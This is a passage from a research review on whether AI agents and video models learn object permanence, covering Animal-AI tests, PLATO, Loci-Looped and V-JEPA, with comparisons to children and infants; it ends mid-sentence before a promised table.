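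The researchers trained five agents with each method, each on a different set of tasks:

| Agent | Training tasks | Distinct tasks (approx.) | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 240 | 2 million |
| 2 | Basic, 300 control | 540 | 4 million |
| 3 | Basic, all control | 2,370 | 8 million |
| 4 | Basic, 300 control, 300 hidden | 840 | 6 million |
| 5 | Basic, all control, 300 hidden | 2,670 | 10 million |

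They then tested every agent on about 4,200 tasks, 1,830 of which had a hidden ball. The hidden-ball tasks were a new kind of scenario for agents 1 to 3, while agents 4 and 5 had trained on some of the test tasks.

For comparison, 30 children aged four to seven played 38 hidden tasks after a tutorial with easier ones. A set of random agents showed how often aimless movement succeeds. The last comparison was with a hand-coded "heuristic" agent, which goes towards a ball when it sees one, steers away from lava and finds its way around walls. It has no memory of anything it has seen. These are the percentages of tasks passed, rounded to whole numbers:

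| Agent | Basic | Cup control | Cup hidden | Grid control | Grid hidden | Chick control | Chick hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| PPO 1 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| PPO 2 | 35 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO 3 | 37 | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| PPO 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
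| Dreamer 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 43 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Dreamer 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heuristic | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

The children did about as well with hidden balls as with visible ones. No trained agent passed more than about a quarter of the hidden tasks in any group. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence.

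Dreamer 3's results on the grid tasks are the clearest evidence against a trained agent. It matched the children on the control tasks, where the ball stayed visible, but passed only 6% of the tasks where the ball was hidden, so trouble operating the game can't explain that failure. However, it had trained on all the control tasks and none of the hidden-ball tasks. Going to a visible green ball had worked in training, much as going right had worked for the CoinRun agents, so little in its training would have led it to learn anything else.

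Dreamer 4 did train on hidden tasks, but it passed only 7% of the hidden cup tasks, no better than the random agents. It did equally badly when the walls were transparent or missing. An agent that always climbed into one of the three cups, chosen at random, should have found the ball about a third of the time. Most of Dreamer 4's failures therefore had some cause other than forgetting which cup the ball was in.

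The results on the basic tasks suggest a problem with training. All ten agents had trained on these tasks, but six passed fewer of them than the random agents did. The step counts are consistent with training on each batch of tasks in turn for 2 million steps. If so, later batches may have overwritten what the agents had learned from earlier ones. Training was also short compared with that of the CoinRun agents, which trained for 256 million steps, at least 25 times as many as any agent here. The results show that these training runs did not produce object permanence, which is roughly how Voudouris and colleagues put it, but they don't show that either method is incapable of learning it.

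### What one pass is worth

The heuristic agent has no memory of the ball once it disappears, yet it passed 49% of the hidden chick tasks, presumably by walking around the walls in its way until the ball came back into view. Passing such a task is therefore poor evidence of object permanence.

The calculation used earlier for the ten walls puts a number on this. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that an agent has permanence or works like the heuristic agent. Let the children's pass rates stand for agents with permanence. After a single pass, the probability of permanence becomes:

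| Hidden task | Children | Heuristic agent | Probability of permanence after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chick | 68.2% | 48.6% | 0.58 |
| Cup | 60.8% | 11.5% | 0.84 |
| Grid | 69.2% | 3.9% | 0.95 |

These figures are rough, because the children played only a small selection of the tasks that the heuristic agent played. But they show why comparison with random movement isn't enough. The heuristic agent has no grasp of object permanence, yet it did nearly twice as well on the hidden chick tasks as Dreamer 4, which passed 25%. A tester who compared Dreamer 4 only with the random agents, which passed 3%, might have credited it with some grasp of permanence.

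The figure of 0.95 for the grid also depends on having only two candidates. An agent that goes to where it last saw the ball should pass the grid tasks easily if it can steer, so passing them does not help rule out this kind of agent.

### Working back from results to abilities

With thousands of results, a tester can compare many explanations at once. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, label every task with its demands, such as the distance to the ball, the time it spends hidden, the number of possible hiding places and whether there are ramps or lava. They treat the agent's ability to meet each demand as an unknown quantity. For demands that come in degrees, the basic formula is

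probability of coping = 1 / (1 + exp(demand − ability)).

The probability of meeting a demand is one half when the agent's ability equals the demand. An agent that steers well but has no memory will still fail, so the model multiplies the probabilities for the separate demands to get the chance of passing the whole task, with an allowance for random lapses. If nothing hides the ball, the factor for object permanence is 1, so control tasks provide evidence only about the other abilities.

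Suppose an agent has object permanence, copes with ramps 90% of the time and has a memory ability of 2 seconds. If the ball is hidden for 1 second, the agent remembers it with probability 0.73 and passes the task with probability 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66. After 4 seconds, these probabilities drop to 0.12 and 0.11. An agent with a perfect memory but no object permanence would do badly after either delay, and one that could not climb ramps would fail the control tasks too. The analysis starts from the agent's actual record of passes and failures, assumes little about its abilities, and finds the combinations of abilities that make that record likely.

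To test the method, Burden and colleagues needed agents whose abilities they already knew. They split into two teams. One team invented 30 synthetic agents, which were rules for how often an agent would pass each kind of task, and used the rules to generate results on 2,188 tasks. The other team built the model and diagnosed the agents from their results, without seeing the rules.

| Type of agent | Number | Example | Diagnosis |
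|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes every task with probability 0.5 | All correct |
| Permanence with a specific weakness | 11 | Passes 95% of tasks, but only 10% of those with lava | Mostly correct |
| Success on some kinds of task only | 12 | Passes basic and cup tasks, fails the rest | Partly correct |
| Fraudster | 2 | Goes to where it last saw the ball | Both wrongly credited with permanence |

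The researchers judged about 75% of the descriptions to be right. Most errors came from features missing from the model. One agent had permanence but usually failed when the wall hiding the ball was bright green. The model did not include colour, and the team diagnosed a slight weakness with lava instead. Another agent passed only the basic and cup tasks. The model also left out task type, so the team concluded that this agent struggled with platforms, which all the other hidden tasks had. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 whose rules used only features in the model.

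The fraudsters' rule fails only in some of the hidden chick tasks, which made up just 36 of the 2,188 tasks. One fraudster passed 99% of all tasks. The model gave both fraudsters the same permanence score as an agent that never failed. The model predicted results on new tasks better than the plain pass rate did for most agents, but not for the fraudsters. This could not have been used to identify them, because the model also didn't beat the pass rate for the agent that passed everything.

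Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Another remedy would be to label the tasks in which the ball moves to a new place after it goes out of sight. One fraudster failed every task where its rule did not work, so this label should separate its passes from its failures almost perfectly. Without either change, a larger battery with the same mix of tasks would probably not have detected the fraudsters.

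In the 2024 experiment, an agent that only imitated an understanding of object permanence would have passed most of the cup and grid tasks if it could steer reasonably well. PPO and Dreamer-v3 did not pass most of them, so they had not learned even this imitation.

### Whether the children are a fair comparison

As in the comparison of chimpanzees with the Standoff networks, the children had years of relevant experience and the agents started from random weights. We therefore can't infer from the children's higher scores whether children or agents learn faster from the same experience. The scores do show that the tasks can be solved through a screen and a controller, so an agent doesn't fail simply because the game is impossible.

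The day-old chicks passed the original, physical version of the test with almost no time to learn, presumably because evolution had supplied much of what they needed. This complicates the complaint about experience, because an agent with random weights lacks innate abilities as well as experience. Comparing it with an animal of any age doesn't separate what the animal learned from what it was born with.

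The game itself also creates unfair differences between children and agents. An earlier study, *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022), tested 52 children aged six to ten against 30 agents from a 2019 competition. The children did much better on the four object-permanence tasks, and no agent reached the average pass mark on those tasks. But the children had twice as much time per task, to allow for slower reactions. Their results also split into two loose groups that were related to experience with joystick games and not to age, so the scores partly measured skill at video games.

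The comparison also rests on only four tasks. The competition's runner-up, an agent called ironbar, passed one that the average child failed, in which a ball rolled out of a red zone and behind a wall. On the other three, ironbar did no better than the average child. A single success like that could reflect an understanding of object permanence, a shortcut or luck.

The same study contains better evidence of shortcuts, from tasks where nothing was hidden. The agents did much worse at a simple navigation task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours, while children's performance barely changed. This comparison measures each group against its own performance with familiar colours, so it doesn't depend on which group had more practice. Comparing hidden and visible versions of a task has the same advantage, provided the agent can do the visible version.

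### Later agents and language models

Longer training has not helped much so far. For their 2025 paper, Voudouris and colleagues trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 for 25 million steps on 300 tasks from the competition's test set, then tested them on those tasks and two variants of each. They added new tasks to the old ones in stages instead of replacing them, which should have reduced forgetting. If the tasks shared the steps equally, each object-permanence task had received roughly 39,000 by the end. Dreamer-v3 beat random movement on four of the ten groups of tasks, but not on the object-permanence group. Overall, it would have come 25th of 64 in the competition, two places above a heuristic agent, and PPO would have come 61st, one place below random movement. The competition's winner had trained for 70 million steps, so 25 million may still be too few.

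Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, have already had a great deal of training, which removes part of the imbalance with children. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Animal-AI without any further training. The models wrote short commands, such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go 10 steps", and could reason in words before acting. Each model played 40 tasks three times, including 12 attempts at object permanence. The models succeeded at object permanence only occasionally, about as often as the competition's agents, while children did clearly better. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference on the easier tasks, and the researchers did not try it on the harder ones.

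These results are weak evidence about whether the models had object permanence. Each model received only one still picture after each set of commands finished, so a ball could roll behind a wall without the model seeing it go. The models also often lined up with a visible ball but narrowly missed it, and they had at most 30 sets of commands per task. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

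No one seems to have published results from the newer models in Animal-AI. Some recent work on object permanence tests video generators instead. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses scenes built with 150 hand-designed programs. Mecattaf and colleagues proposed running language models on O-PIAAGETS, whose matched controls would help determine whether a model failed because it steered badly or because it lost track of the ball. For that to work, the model would have to receive pictures throughout the hiding, and blackout tasks would have to make up a much larger share of the tasks than 36 in 2,188.

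## Learning from about a day of simulated scenes: PLATO and object-based models

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) presents PLATO, a network built at the AI company DeepMind. PLATO only watches and predicts, so unlike the agents in Animal-AI, it cannot fail a test by steering badly. In violation-of-expectation tests, its prediction errors were larger for impossible events than for possible ones, even when the part that makes the predictions had trained on only about 28 hours of video.

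### From pixels to object codes

Along with each video frame, PLATO receives a segmentation mask, a map of which pixels belong to which object, from the simulator that draws the scenes. The masks divide the frame into up to eight pictures, each showing the visible part of one object (the floor counts as an object). A perception module compresses each picture into a code of 16 numbers, from which a decoder can redraw it. Nobody specified what the numbers should mean, but training made some of them correspond to properties such as height, width and position.

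A second module, the dynamics predictor, receives the codes from all the frames so far and predicts each object's code in the next one. It has a separate memory for each object but uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns about one ball applies to every ball. It also computes how each object affects each of the others, which allows a block to stop a ball. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual codes. To measure surprise, the researchers decode both codes into pictures and add up the squared differences between their pixels:

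surprise = Σₜ Σₖ (actual picture of object k at time t + 1 − predicted picture)².

When a ball rolls behind a pillar, its mask becomes empty, but the ball keeps its place in the list. The predictor has to use the ball's earlier codes to predict when and where it will reappear.

### Five concepts in unfamiliar events

The training set contained 300,000 simulated two-second clips. A program built them from eight kinds of building block, including rolling balls, collisions, stacks, ramps, containers and a curtain that came down and went up again. It varied colours, sizes and positions at random. The clips used the same basic shapes as the tests but included none of the test events.

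For each test, the researchers made two physically possible videos that shared a frame in the middle, then joined the beginning of each to the end of the other. In one video, for example, a plank falls onto a block and comes to rest at an angle. In the other, it falls on an empty floor and lies flat. Swapping the endings produces one video in which the plank lies flat where the block should be and another in which it leans on nothing.

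The impossible pair contains the same frames as the possible pair, and the same steps from one frame to the next. A preference for certain pictures, which Bogartz and colleagues suspected in the drawbridge experiment, would therefore cancel out. PLATO passed a test if its total surprise was greater for the impossible pair, so random guessing would pass 50% of the tests on average.

The comparison models had no masks and encoded each frame as a whole. One had a code of 16 numbers, the size of a single object code in PLATO. The other had 128, as many as PLATO's eight codes together, and its predictor had about four million more weights than PLATO's. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 tests passed for each concept, averaged over five training runs:

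| Concept | Example of a violation | PLATO | Whole-frame code, 128 numbers | Whole-frame code, 16 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes behind two pillars without appearing between them | 89.1 | 70.5 | 54.8 |
| Directional inertia | A ball that hits a block at an angle goes back the way it came | 72.7 | 69.4 | 45.2 |
| Solidity | A tall block sinks through the bottom of a container | 71.9 | 50.3 | 36.5 |
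| Object persistence | A plank lies flat where a block should be | 67.8 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Unchangeableness | Objects have changed places or looks when a curtain rises | 65.6 | 49.3 | 53.8 |

PLATO scored reliably above chance on all five concepts. The larger comparison model came close to PLATO on directional inertia, the only concept in which nothing hides the violation. However, its five runs varied so much that even this result could be due to chance. On object persistence, the closest of the five concepts to object permanence, the larger model scored no better than chance.

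PLATO still failed nearly a third of the persistence tests. Some of these failures may come from how surprise is measured, since errors in predicting ordinary motion also count as surprise and can outweigh the effect of a violation. Memory probably mattered too. Piloto and colleagues tested a version whose predictor carried no memory from one frame to the next, though it still received all the earlier codes. This version did poorly on persistence and unchangeableness, which involve the longest occlusions.

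PLATO's lowest score was on the unchangeableness test, even though training had included curtains that came down and went up again, which made this test look more familiar than most. The researchers also note that the objects might have moved on their own behind the curtain without otherwise changing.

### What the 28 hours leave out

The figure of 28 hours is correct for what it measures, because 50,000 clips of two seconds last 27.8 hours. (The main text of the paper puts the full training set at about 52 days, but 300,000 such clips last just under seven, the figure given in its methods section.) To find how much video the predictor needed, the researchers trained three copies on each of several amounts and averaged the scores over the five concepts:

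| Clips used to train the predictor | Length of video | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50.4% |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 64.4% |
| 50,000 | 28 hours | 75.2% |
| 100,000 | 56 hours | 75.3% |
| 200,000 | 4.6 days | 75.6% |
| 300,000 | 6.9 days | 72.4% |

With 10,000 clips, the copies' scores varied too much for their average to be reliably above chance. Beyond 50,000, more clips of the same kinds brought no clear improvement.

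But only the predictor was limited to 28 hours of video. The perception module had already trained on frames from all 300,000 clips, so PLATO as a whole used nearly a week of video. The predictor also saw each of its 50,000 clips about 3,300 times, because training ran for 1.3 million steps with 128 clips each, regardless of how many clips were in the training set. Counting repeats, it saw more than ten years of video.

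Even so, object codes seem to have reduced the amount of training data needed. PLATO passed 75% of the tests after its predictor trained on 50,000 clips, while the larger whole-frame model passed 58% after training on all 300,000. Piloto and colleagues suggest that dividing a scene into objects helps the network learn rules that hold for objects in general rather than details of particular scenes. In preliminary work, they trained both kinds of model on events much closer to the tests, and PLATO's advantage was considerably smaller. Object codes may therefore matter most when a test differs from the training data.

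### Transfer to the ADEPT scenes

All the tests so far came from the team that made the training clips. Piloto and colleagues also tested PLATO, without retraining, on ADEPT, a collection of simulated scenes that another group published in 2019. Its objects included rabbits and bowling pins, which were not in PLATO's training clips. Two of the three kinds of scene recreated the 1985 drawbridge experiment, with a plank that swung up as well as down. PLATO's surprise score was higher for the impossible video in 79.0% of pairs in one version and 96.5% in the other. In the third kind of scene, where a ball rolled towards a wall, disappeared from view and turned up on the far side, the figure was 76.5%.

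This is good evidence that PLATO had learned more than the look of its training scenes. But these copies had trained on the full set, so the result doesn't show what PLATO learns from 28 hours. ADEPT also doesn't match its videos frame by frame, so differences between the pictures may have contributed to the scores. PLATO could be tested on only three of ADEPT's eight kinds of scene, because it needs masks that list the objects in the same order throughout. One kind came with such masks, and the researchers wrote special procedures to reorder the masks for the other two.

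### Whether the labels supplied the abstraction

PLATO's masks give it two kinds of information that a camera does not. They show which pixels form one object, and their fixed order shows which object in one frame is the same as which object in the next. The fixed order is the greater problem for a claim about object permanence. When a ball comes out from behind a pillar, its code returns to the same place in the list, so PLATO never has to work out that this is the ball that went in. Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, object that the masks let PLATO avoid the challenge of learning permanence, and that short occlusions and access to every earlier code made its task even easier.

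Piloto and colleagues acknowledge that PLATO has this privileged information. They reply that other methods can now extract objects from video without labels, and that the labels alone do not explain the results, since PLATO with an untrained predictor received the same labels and scored at chance. They also cite another group's model, which had masks but did not process objects separately, and failed similar tests.

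The untrained predictor is a weak control because it can't predict anything sensible from any input. The reply shows that labels alone are not enough, but the objection was that PLATO might not have learned object permanence without them. An experiment could test this by keeping the masks and shuffling the objects' places in the list whenever one reappears.

Traub and colleagues took a more direct approach and built Loci-Looped, a network that has to find and follow the objects itself. It has a fixed number of slots, each of which can represent one object by a code for its appearance and another for its position. Training mainly rewards it for predicting the next frame. At each step, a gate in every slot combines what the network has just observed with what it had predicted:

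new code = α × observed code + (1 − α) × predicted code.

If α is 0, the slot doesn't use the picture and keeps updating the object from its own predictions, as it should while a screen hides the object. The network learns to set α, but a small penalty for every open gate makes it rely more on predictions. Even with objects in plain view, the predicted codes made up 91% of the mixture on average, so the network was in effect being trained for occlusion all the time.

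Traub and colleagues trained Loci-Looped on 1,000 ADEPT videos, in which objects moved in straight lines at constant speed and sometimes passed behind one another. They tested it on 35 videos where one or two objects crossed behind a large screen. When the objects left the scene, 96.6% of the slots that had picked up an object before the screen hid it still located it to within a tenth of the image's diagonal. The figure was 7.4% for a version without the gate, and 43.6% when a fixed rule set the gate according to how much of the object was visible.

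In another 11 videos, one of two objects never came out from behind the screen. When the missing object was due to reappear, Loci-Looped's prediction error was slightly higher for it than for objects that did reappear. The difference was clear once the screen fell over and revealed nothing. Until then, the network tended to represent the missing object as remaining behind the screen. Training had included no such disappearances.

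These two results answer part of the objection by showing that a network can learn to follow a hidden object, and to expect it back, without anyone labelling the objects or matching them from frame to frame. Other experiments with Loci-Looped are less relevant to it. In one, the whole picture sometimes went black, but the network had trained with the same blackouts. A black frame also makes it obvious that information is missing, whereas the picture still looks normal when an object disappears behind a screen.

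Loci-Looped receives a picture of each scene's empty background, and the first stage of training uses it to find the pixels where something stands in front. These pixels show where there are objects, but not which pixels belong to which object. The slots and the gate also build in the assumption that the world consists of lasting things whose states can be predicted while they are out of sight. So the designers supplied part of the abstraction through the network's structure instead of through labels. The surprise test involved only objects that moved steadily and then vanished, so it doesn't show that PLATO's other four concepts can be learned this way.

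### Three occlusion rules learned together

A network without object codes can also learn about occlusion if the tests closely resemble its training data. In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) trained a video-prediction network on about 100,000 short sequences in which an object passed behind two columns. The columns were either separate or joined at the top or bottom to form a single screen with a gap. In the impossible test videos, the object went behind the first column and came out from behind the second without appearing in between.

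Infants learn what to expect in stages. At about two and a half months, they don't expect to see the object between the columns if anything connects the columns. By three months, they expect to see it if the connection is at the top, and by three and a half months, they also expect to see it if the connection is at the bottom and shorter than the object. The network didn't follow this order, since its success on the three arrangements rose at about the same rate during training. By the end of training, its measured surprise was higher for the impossible video in most pairs of each kind. Fully trained networks with less capacity to represent the scene didn't reproduce the infants' order either.

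The training data alone may explain this. They included all three arrangements from the start, so little in training would have led the network to learn a cruder rule first. An earlier study found the infants' order in simpler networks, but those were trained on flat images and given the correct answers about what was visible. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could not say which differences mattered.

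Their result also fits Piloto and colleagues' preliminary finding that object codes help less when training resembles the tests. A network trained on thousands of objects crossing the gap between two columns can predict another crossing without representing the object while it is hidden. Its surprise when the gap stays empty is therefore weaker evidence of object permanence than PLATO's success with unfamiliar events.

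Infants refine their expectations about occlusion for most of their first year. According to Lin et al. (2024), they take account of an object's size by three and a half months, its shape by four and a half, its pattern by seven and a half and its colour by eleven and a half. PLATO's test of unchangeableness mixed several such properties, so it can't show whether the network learned them in a particular order.

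### Teaching infants a rule with a few events

Infants can learn some physical rules from far fewer events than these networks, if the events are well chosen. *Regularity detection and explanation-based learning jointly support learning about physical events* (Wang, 2019) summarises two studies by Renée Baillargeon and colleagues. The first tested whether nine-month-olds could learn that a cover lowered over an object has to be as tall as the object to hide it completely, which infants usually don't notice until they are about a year old. The researchers showed them two or three pairs of events with the same object, which disappeared fully under a tall cover but stuck out from under a short one. Afterwards, the infants looked longer when a new cover and object broke the rule.

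The second study taught infants that a lopsided object stays on a platform only if its larger half is supported. Three pairs of events were enough at 11 months, and two at 12 months.

Both studies included versions of the teaching that failed. The infants learned nothing from pairs of events with the same outcome, even though everything else was unchanged. Pairs with contrasting outcomes served the same purpose as the discriminating levels in CoinRun. The infants also failed to learn rules that contradicted basic principles, for example that solid objects keep their size.

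Wang's experiments tested this last condition with trick events in which a short cover hid a tall object completely and a taller cover did not. After three pairs of events, infants of three and a half months noticed when the tall cover behaved normally. Infants of six and a half months did not, unless Wang first gave them a way to make sense of the trick. Wang thinks the younger infants just picked up the pattern, while the older ones looked for a rule they could explain. If so, what infants already know helps them learn from a few sensible examples and keeps them from adopting rules based on senseless ones. PLATO's predictor started from random weights, so it had no prior knowledge with which to reject senseless examples.

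The infants' new rules applied to new objects, but infants in their first year generally don't carry a rule over to other kinds of event. At three and a half months, they know that height matters when an object goes behind a screen, but they don't know this for an object going into a container until seven and a half months, or under a cover until about twelve. A single hint can sometimes lead them to apply the rule to another kind of event earlier. In *Inducing Infants to Detect a Physical Violation in a Single Trial*, eight-month-olds noticed an impossible covering event after the experimenters first stood the cover in front of the object, which turned the start of the trial into an occlusion event.

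The infants saw only four or six teaching events, compared with PLATO's 50,000 clips, but they already had nine months of experience. That is more than 2,000 waking hours, using Piloto and colleagues' figure of eight hours a day. The infants were adding one rule to what they knew, whereas PLATO's predictor had to learn all its physics from its clips. It would be fairer to train PLATO without covering events and then add two or three contrasting pairs. If PLATO then passed tests with new covers, it would have learned the rule from about as few events as the infants did.

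### Whether objects still save data

Since PLATO, general video models have weakened the case that a network needs built-in objects to learn from this little footage. V-JEPA, which Garrido and colleagues tested in 2025, has no object codes or object masks. A version trained on a week of unique natural video still did better than chance on tests of intuitive physics. PLATO needed almost the same amount of video, counting the clips for its perception module, and it also needed perfect labels for every object.

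The two designs may still differ in efficiency. PLATO's clips were simple and packed with collisions and falls, while a week of natural video contains far more visual detail and perhaps fewer informative events, and the tests also differed. To measure how much object structure reduces the data a model needs, researchers would have to train both designs on the same recordings, reduce the hours step by step and count the footage used to train every component, including any ready-made system that finds the objects. No one seems to have published such a comparison for tests of hidden objects, so the best evidence that object structure reduces the data needed is still PLATO's advantage over its own whole-frame versions in 2022.

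## Learning from a week of natural video: V-JEPA and child-recorded footage

V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) is a family of networks built at Meta. They learn from ordinary video by filling in removed regions, without labels showing which pixels form an object. Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA to test whether a network trained only on natural video can learn what to expect of hidden objects.

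### Filling in missing regions

A training clip has 16 frames and lasts at most three seconds. The network divides it into 1,568 patches, each 16 pixels square and two frames long. The training program then masks large blocks of the picture, which stay in the same place throughout the clip. The encoder turns the visible patches into internal representations, and the predictor uses these to infer the representations of the masked patches. A second encoder receives the whole clip and supplies the targets. Training reduces the total absolute difference:

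error = |predicted representations of the masked patches − target representations|.

Many details of a video are unpredictable, such as the exact pattern of ripples in a sink. Networks that predict pixels lose accuracy on these details even when they follow the objects well, whereas V-JEPA's encoder can leave them out. The encoder could also leave out everything and give every clip the same representation, which would bring the error to zero. To guard against this, the training program sets the second encoder's weights to a slowly changing average of the first's, instead of adjusting the second encoder to reduce the error.

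Masking large blocks of the video is not essential for learning intuitive physics. When Garrido and colleagues masked 90% of the patches at random instead, accuracy on one test fell by only about five percentage points. Large blocks might seem to train the network directly for occlusion, because an object that crosses one disappears at one edge and returns at the other, much as it would behind a screen.

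After training, the same two parts can measure surprise. The encoder receives the first C frames of a short window, the predictor infers the representations of the next M frames, and the researchers compare these with the real ones:

surprise at time t = |predicted representations of the next M frames − actual representations|.

They slide the window along the video and average the results. For a matched pair of videos, the network is right if the impossible one has the higher average. On the IntPhys test, the window covered 16 frames, about two seconds, so nothing that happened earlier could affect the prediction.

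### Results on IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel

Garrido and colleagues tested their models on three existing benchmarks and used none of the benchmark videos for training. IntPhys shows simple simulated scenes in which objects pass behind screens, and its paired videos match pixel for pixel except for the impossible event. GRASP is also simulated and covers more physical properties, but its pairs match less closely. InfLevel contains real recordings of objects and containers. The largest V-JEPA they tested identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained networks of the same design scored near 50%, as did the pixel-predicting network VideoMAEv2 and two multimodal language models.

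To compare individual properties, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on tutorial videos and set them against 20 untrained networks. These are the properties on which training brought a reliable gain, with the percentage of pairs judged correctly:

| Benchmark | Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity of motion | 86.3 | 51.2 |
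| IntPhys | Constancy of shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity of motion | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on solidity in either GRASP or InfLevel, on collisions or colour constancy in GRASP, or on gravity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are hard to interpret because V-JEPA's window is too short to include both the main event and an earlier clip that shows whether a cup has a bottom. Without that clip, the main event does not show whether an object should fall through the cup. This problem does not explain the failures on solidity and collisions in GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects seldom interact in the training videos, or that the frame rate is too low to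 capture the moment of contact.

The researchers got 66% on GRASP by choosing, for each property, the number of context frames that gave the best result. They did the same for the untrained networks, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute scores are upper limits. They found that a fixed context of two frames lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. However, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7%, which is about chance, for the original V-JEPA on GRASP with a context of two frames and predictions for the next 14. The two groups averaged their results differently and may have used different trained copies, but the gap is still a reason for some caution about the 66%.

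The IntPhys result is firmer, because it held up on a private test set with 3,600 videos for each property. On matched pairs where the violation happened out of sight, the largest V-JEPA was wrong about object permanence in only 0.56% of cases, compared with 15% for people. Judging single videos was much harder. The error there is the chance that a possible video has a higher surprise score than an impossible one, so guessing gives 50%:

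| Judge | Hidden violation of permanence, matched pairs | Hidden violation of permanence, single videos |
|---|---|---|
| Largest V-JEPA | 0.56% | 28.1% |
| Smaller V-JEPA | 1.8% | 41.7% |
| People | 15.0% | 30.0% |

For each network, the table uses either the average or the maximum surprise over the video, whichever gave the lower error. The smaller network was nearly perfect on pairs but close to chance on single videos. Most of its surprise seems to come from how hard a scene is to predict in general. A missing object adds only a little, which shows up only after subtracting the surprise for an otherwise identical video. This is still evidence of a learned expectation, but a weak one compared with the other things that affect prediction error.

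### What a week of video amounts to

Most of V-JEPA's usual training video comes from HowTo100M, a collection of about 1.2 million online tutorials totaling about 15 years. Garrido and colleagues retrained the smaller network on random samples of these tutorials. Trained on only 0.1% of them, or 128 hours, the network was still right on more than 70% of pairs for each of the three properties in IntPhys. There were 60 pairs per property, so guessing would seldom reach that level. Larger samples made little difference.

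The "week" of video is 128 hours, or about five and a third days of continuous footage. But every network in this comparison trained for the same number of steps, which the researchers equate to 30 years of video. That is about 263,000 hours, or roughly 2,050 passes through the same recordings. The training settings give a slightly lower total of 26 years, or 1,800 passes, based on 90,000 steps with 3,072 three-second clips each.

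Each pass was different because the program masked different blocks and cropped and flipped the pictures at random. One recording of a hand putting a cup behind a kettle could produce thousands of slightly different prediction problems, but these variations added no new objects or scenes. The experiment shows that a small set of natural scenes can be enough when the network trains on it for a very long time. It doesn't show what V-JEPA would learn from watching the 128 hours once, and nobody seems to have tested this.

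The choice of recordings mattered more than their amount. V-JEPA's standard training set combines three collections, and the researchers also trained the smaller network on each one alone:

| Collection | Contents | Approximate size | Result on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something-v2 | People doing small things with objects, such as throwing or uncovering them | 200,000 clips of a few seconds | Almost at chance |
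| Kinetics 710 | Activities such as kayaking and ironing | 650,000 clips of 10 seconds | Above chance |
| HowTo100M | Tutorials, for example on cooking | 1.2 million videos of 6.5 minutes | Best |

The first collection surprisingly did worst, even though videos of things being covered and uncovered show object permanence about as directly as natural video can. Its small size can't be the whole reason. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhiZero*, trained another video model on 245 hours of it, so the collection is about twice as long as the 128 hours of tutorials that were enough.

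Counting clips is even more misleading. The network learned more about hidden objects from 128 hours of tutorials, only about 1,200 videos at six and a half minutes each, than from 200,000 short clips. In another experiment, Garrido and colleagues reduced the tutorials by keeping either a sample of whole videos or only the middle of every video, which preserved the number of different scenes but meant that less happened in each. At equal total length, whole videos usually gave better results. The network still did well with 2% of every video, about eight seconds each.

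Both comparisons suggest that a variety of events in one setting matters more than a variety of settings. This may be because a long tutorial shows the same kitchen with its objects in many different positions, so the network has to predict what comes next from the objects' movements rather than from the look of the room. This would resemble the contrasting pairs of events that taught infants about covers. However, the collections also differ in subject, camera work and editing, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

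### A harder test

Four months after publishing these results, much the same group at Meta released *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a test on which V-JEPA did little better than chance. Its photorealistic scenes test permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their properties. In every scene, an object is hidden either by a screen or because the camera turns away and back again. The objects stay out of sight for longer than in earlier benchmarks, and the backgrounds and tasks are more varied.

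The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it. The ball either carries straight on or changes course as if it had hit something. Carrying on is possible without the brick and impossible with it, and the reverse holds for changing course. A network whose prediction error is always higher for one of the two movements will get one pair right and the other wrong, and so will score exactly 50%. These are the percentages each network judged correctly on the old and new tests:

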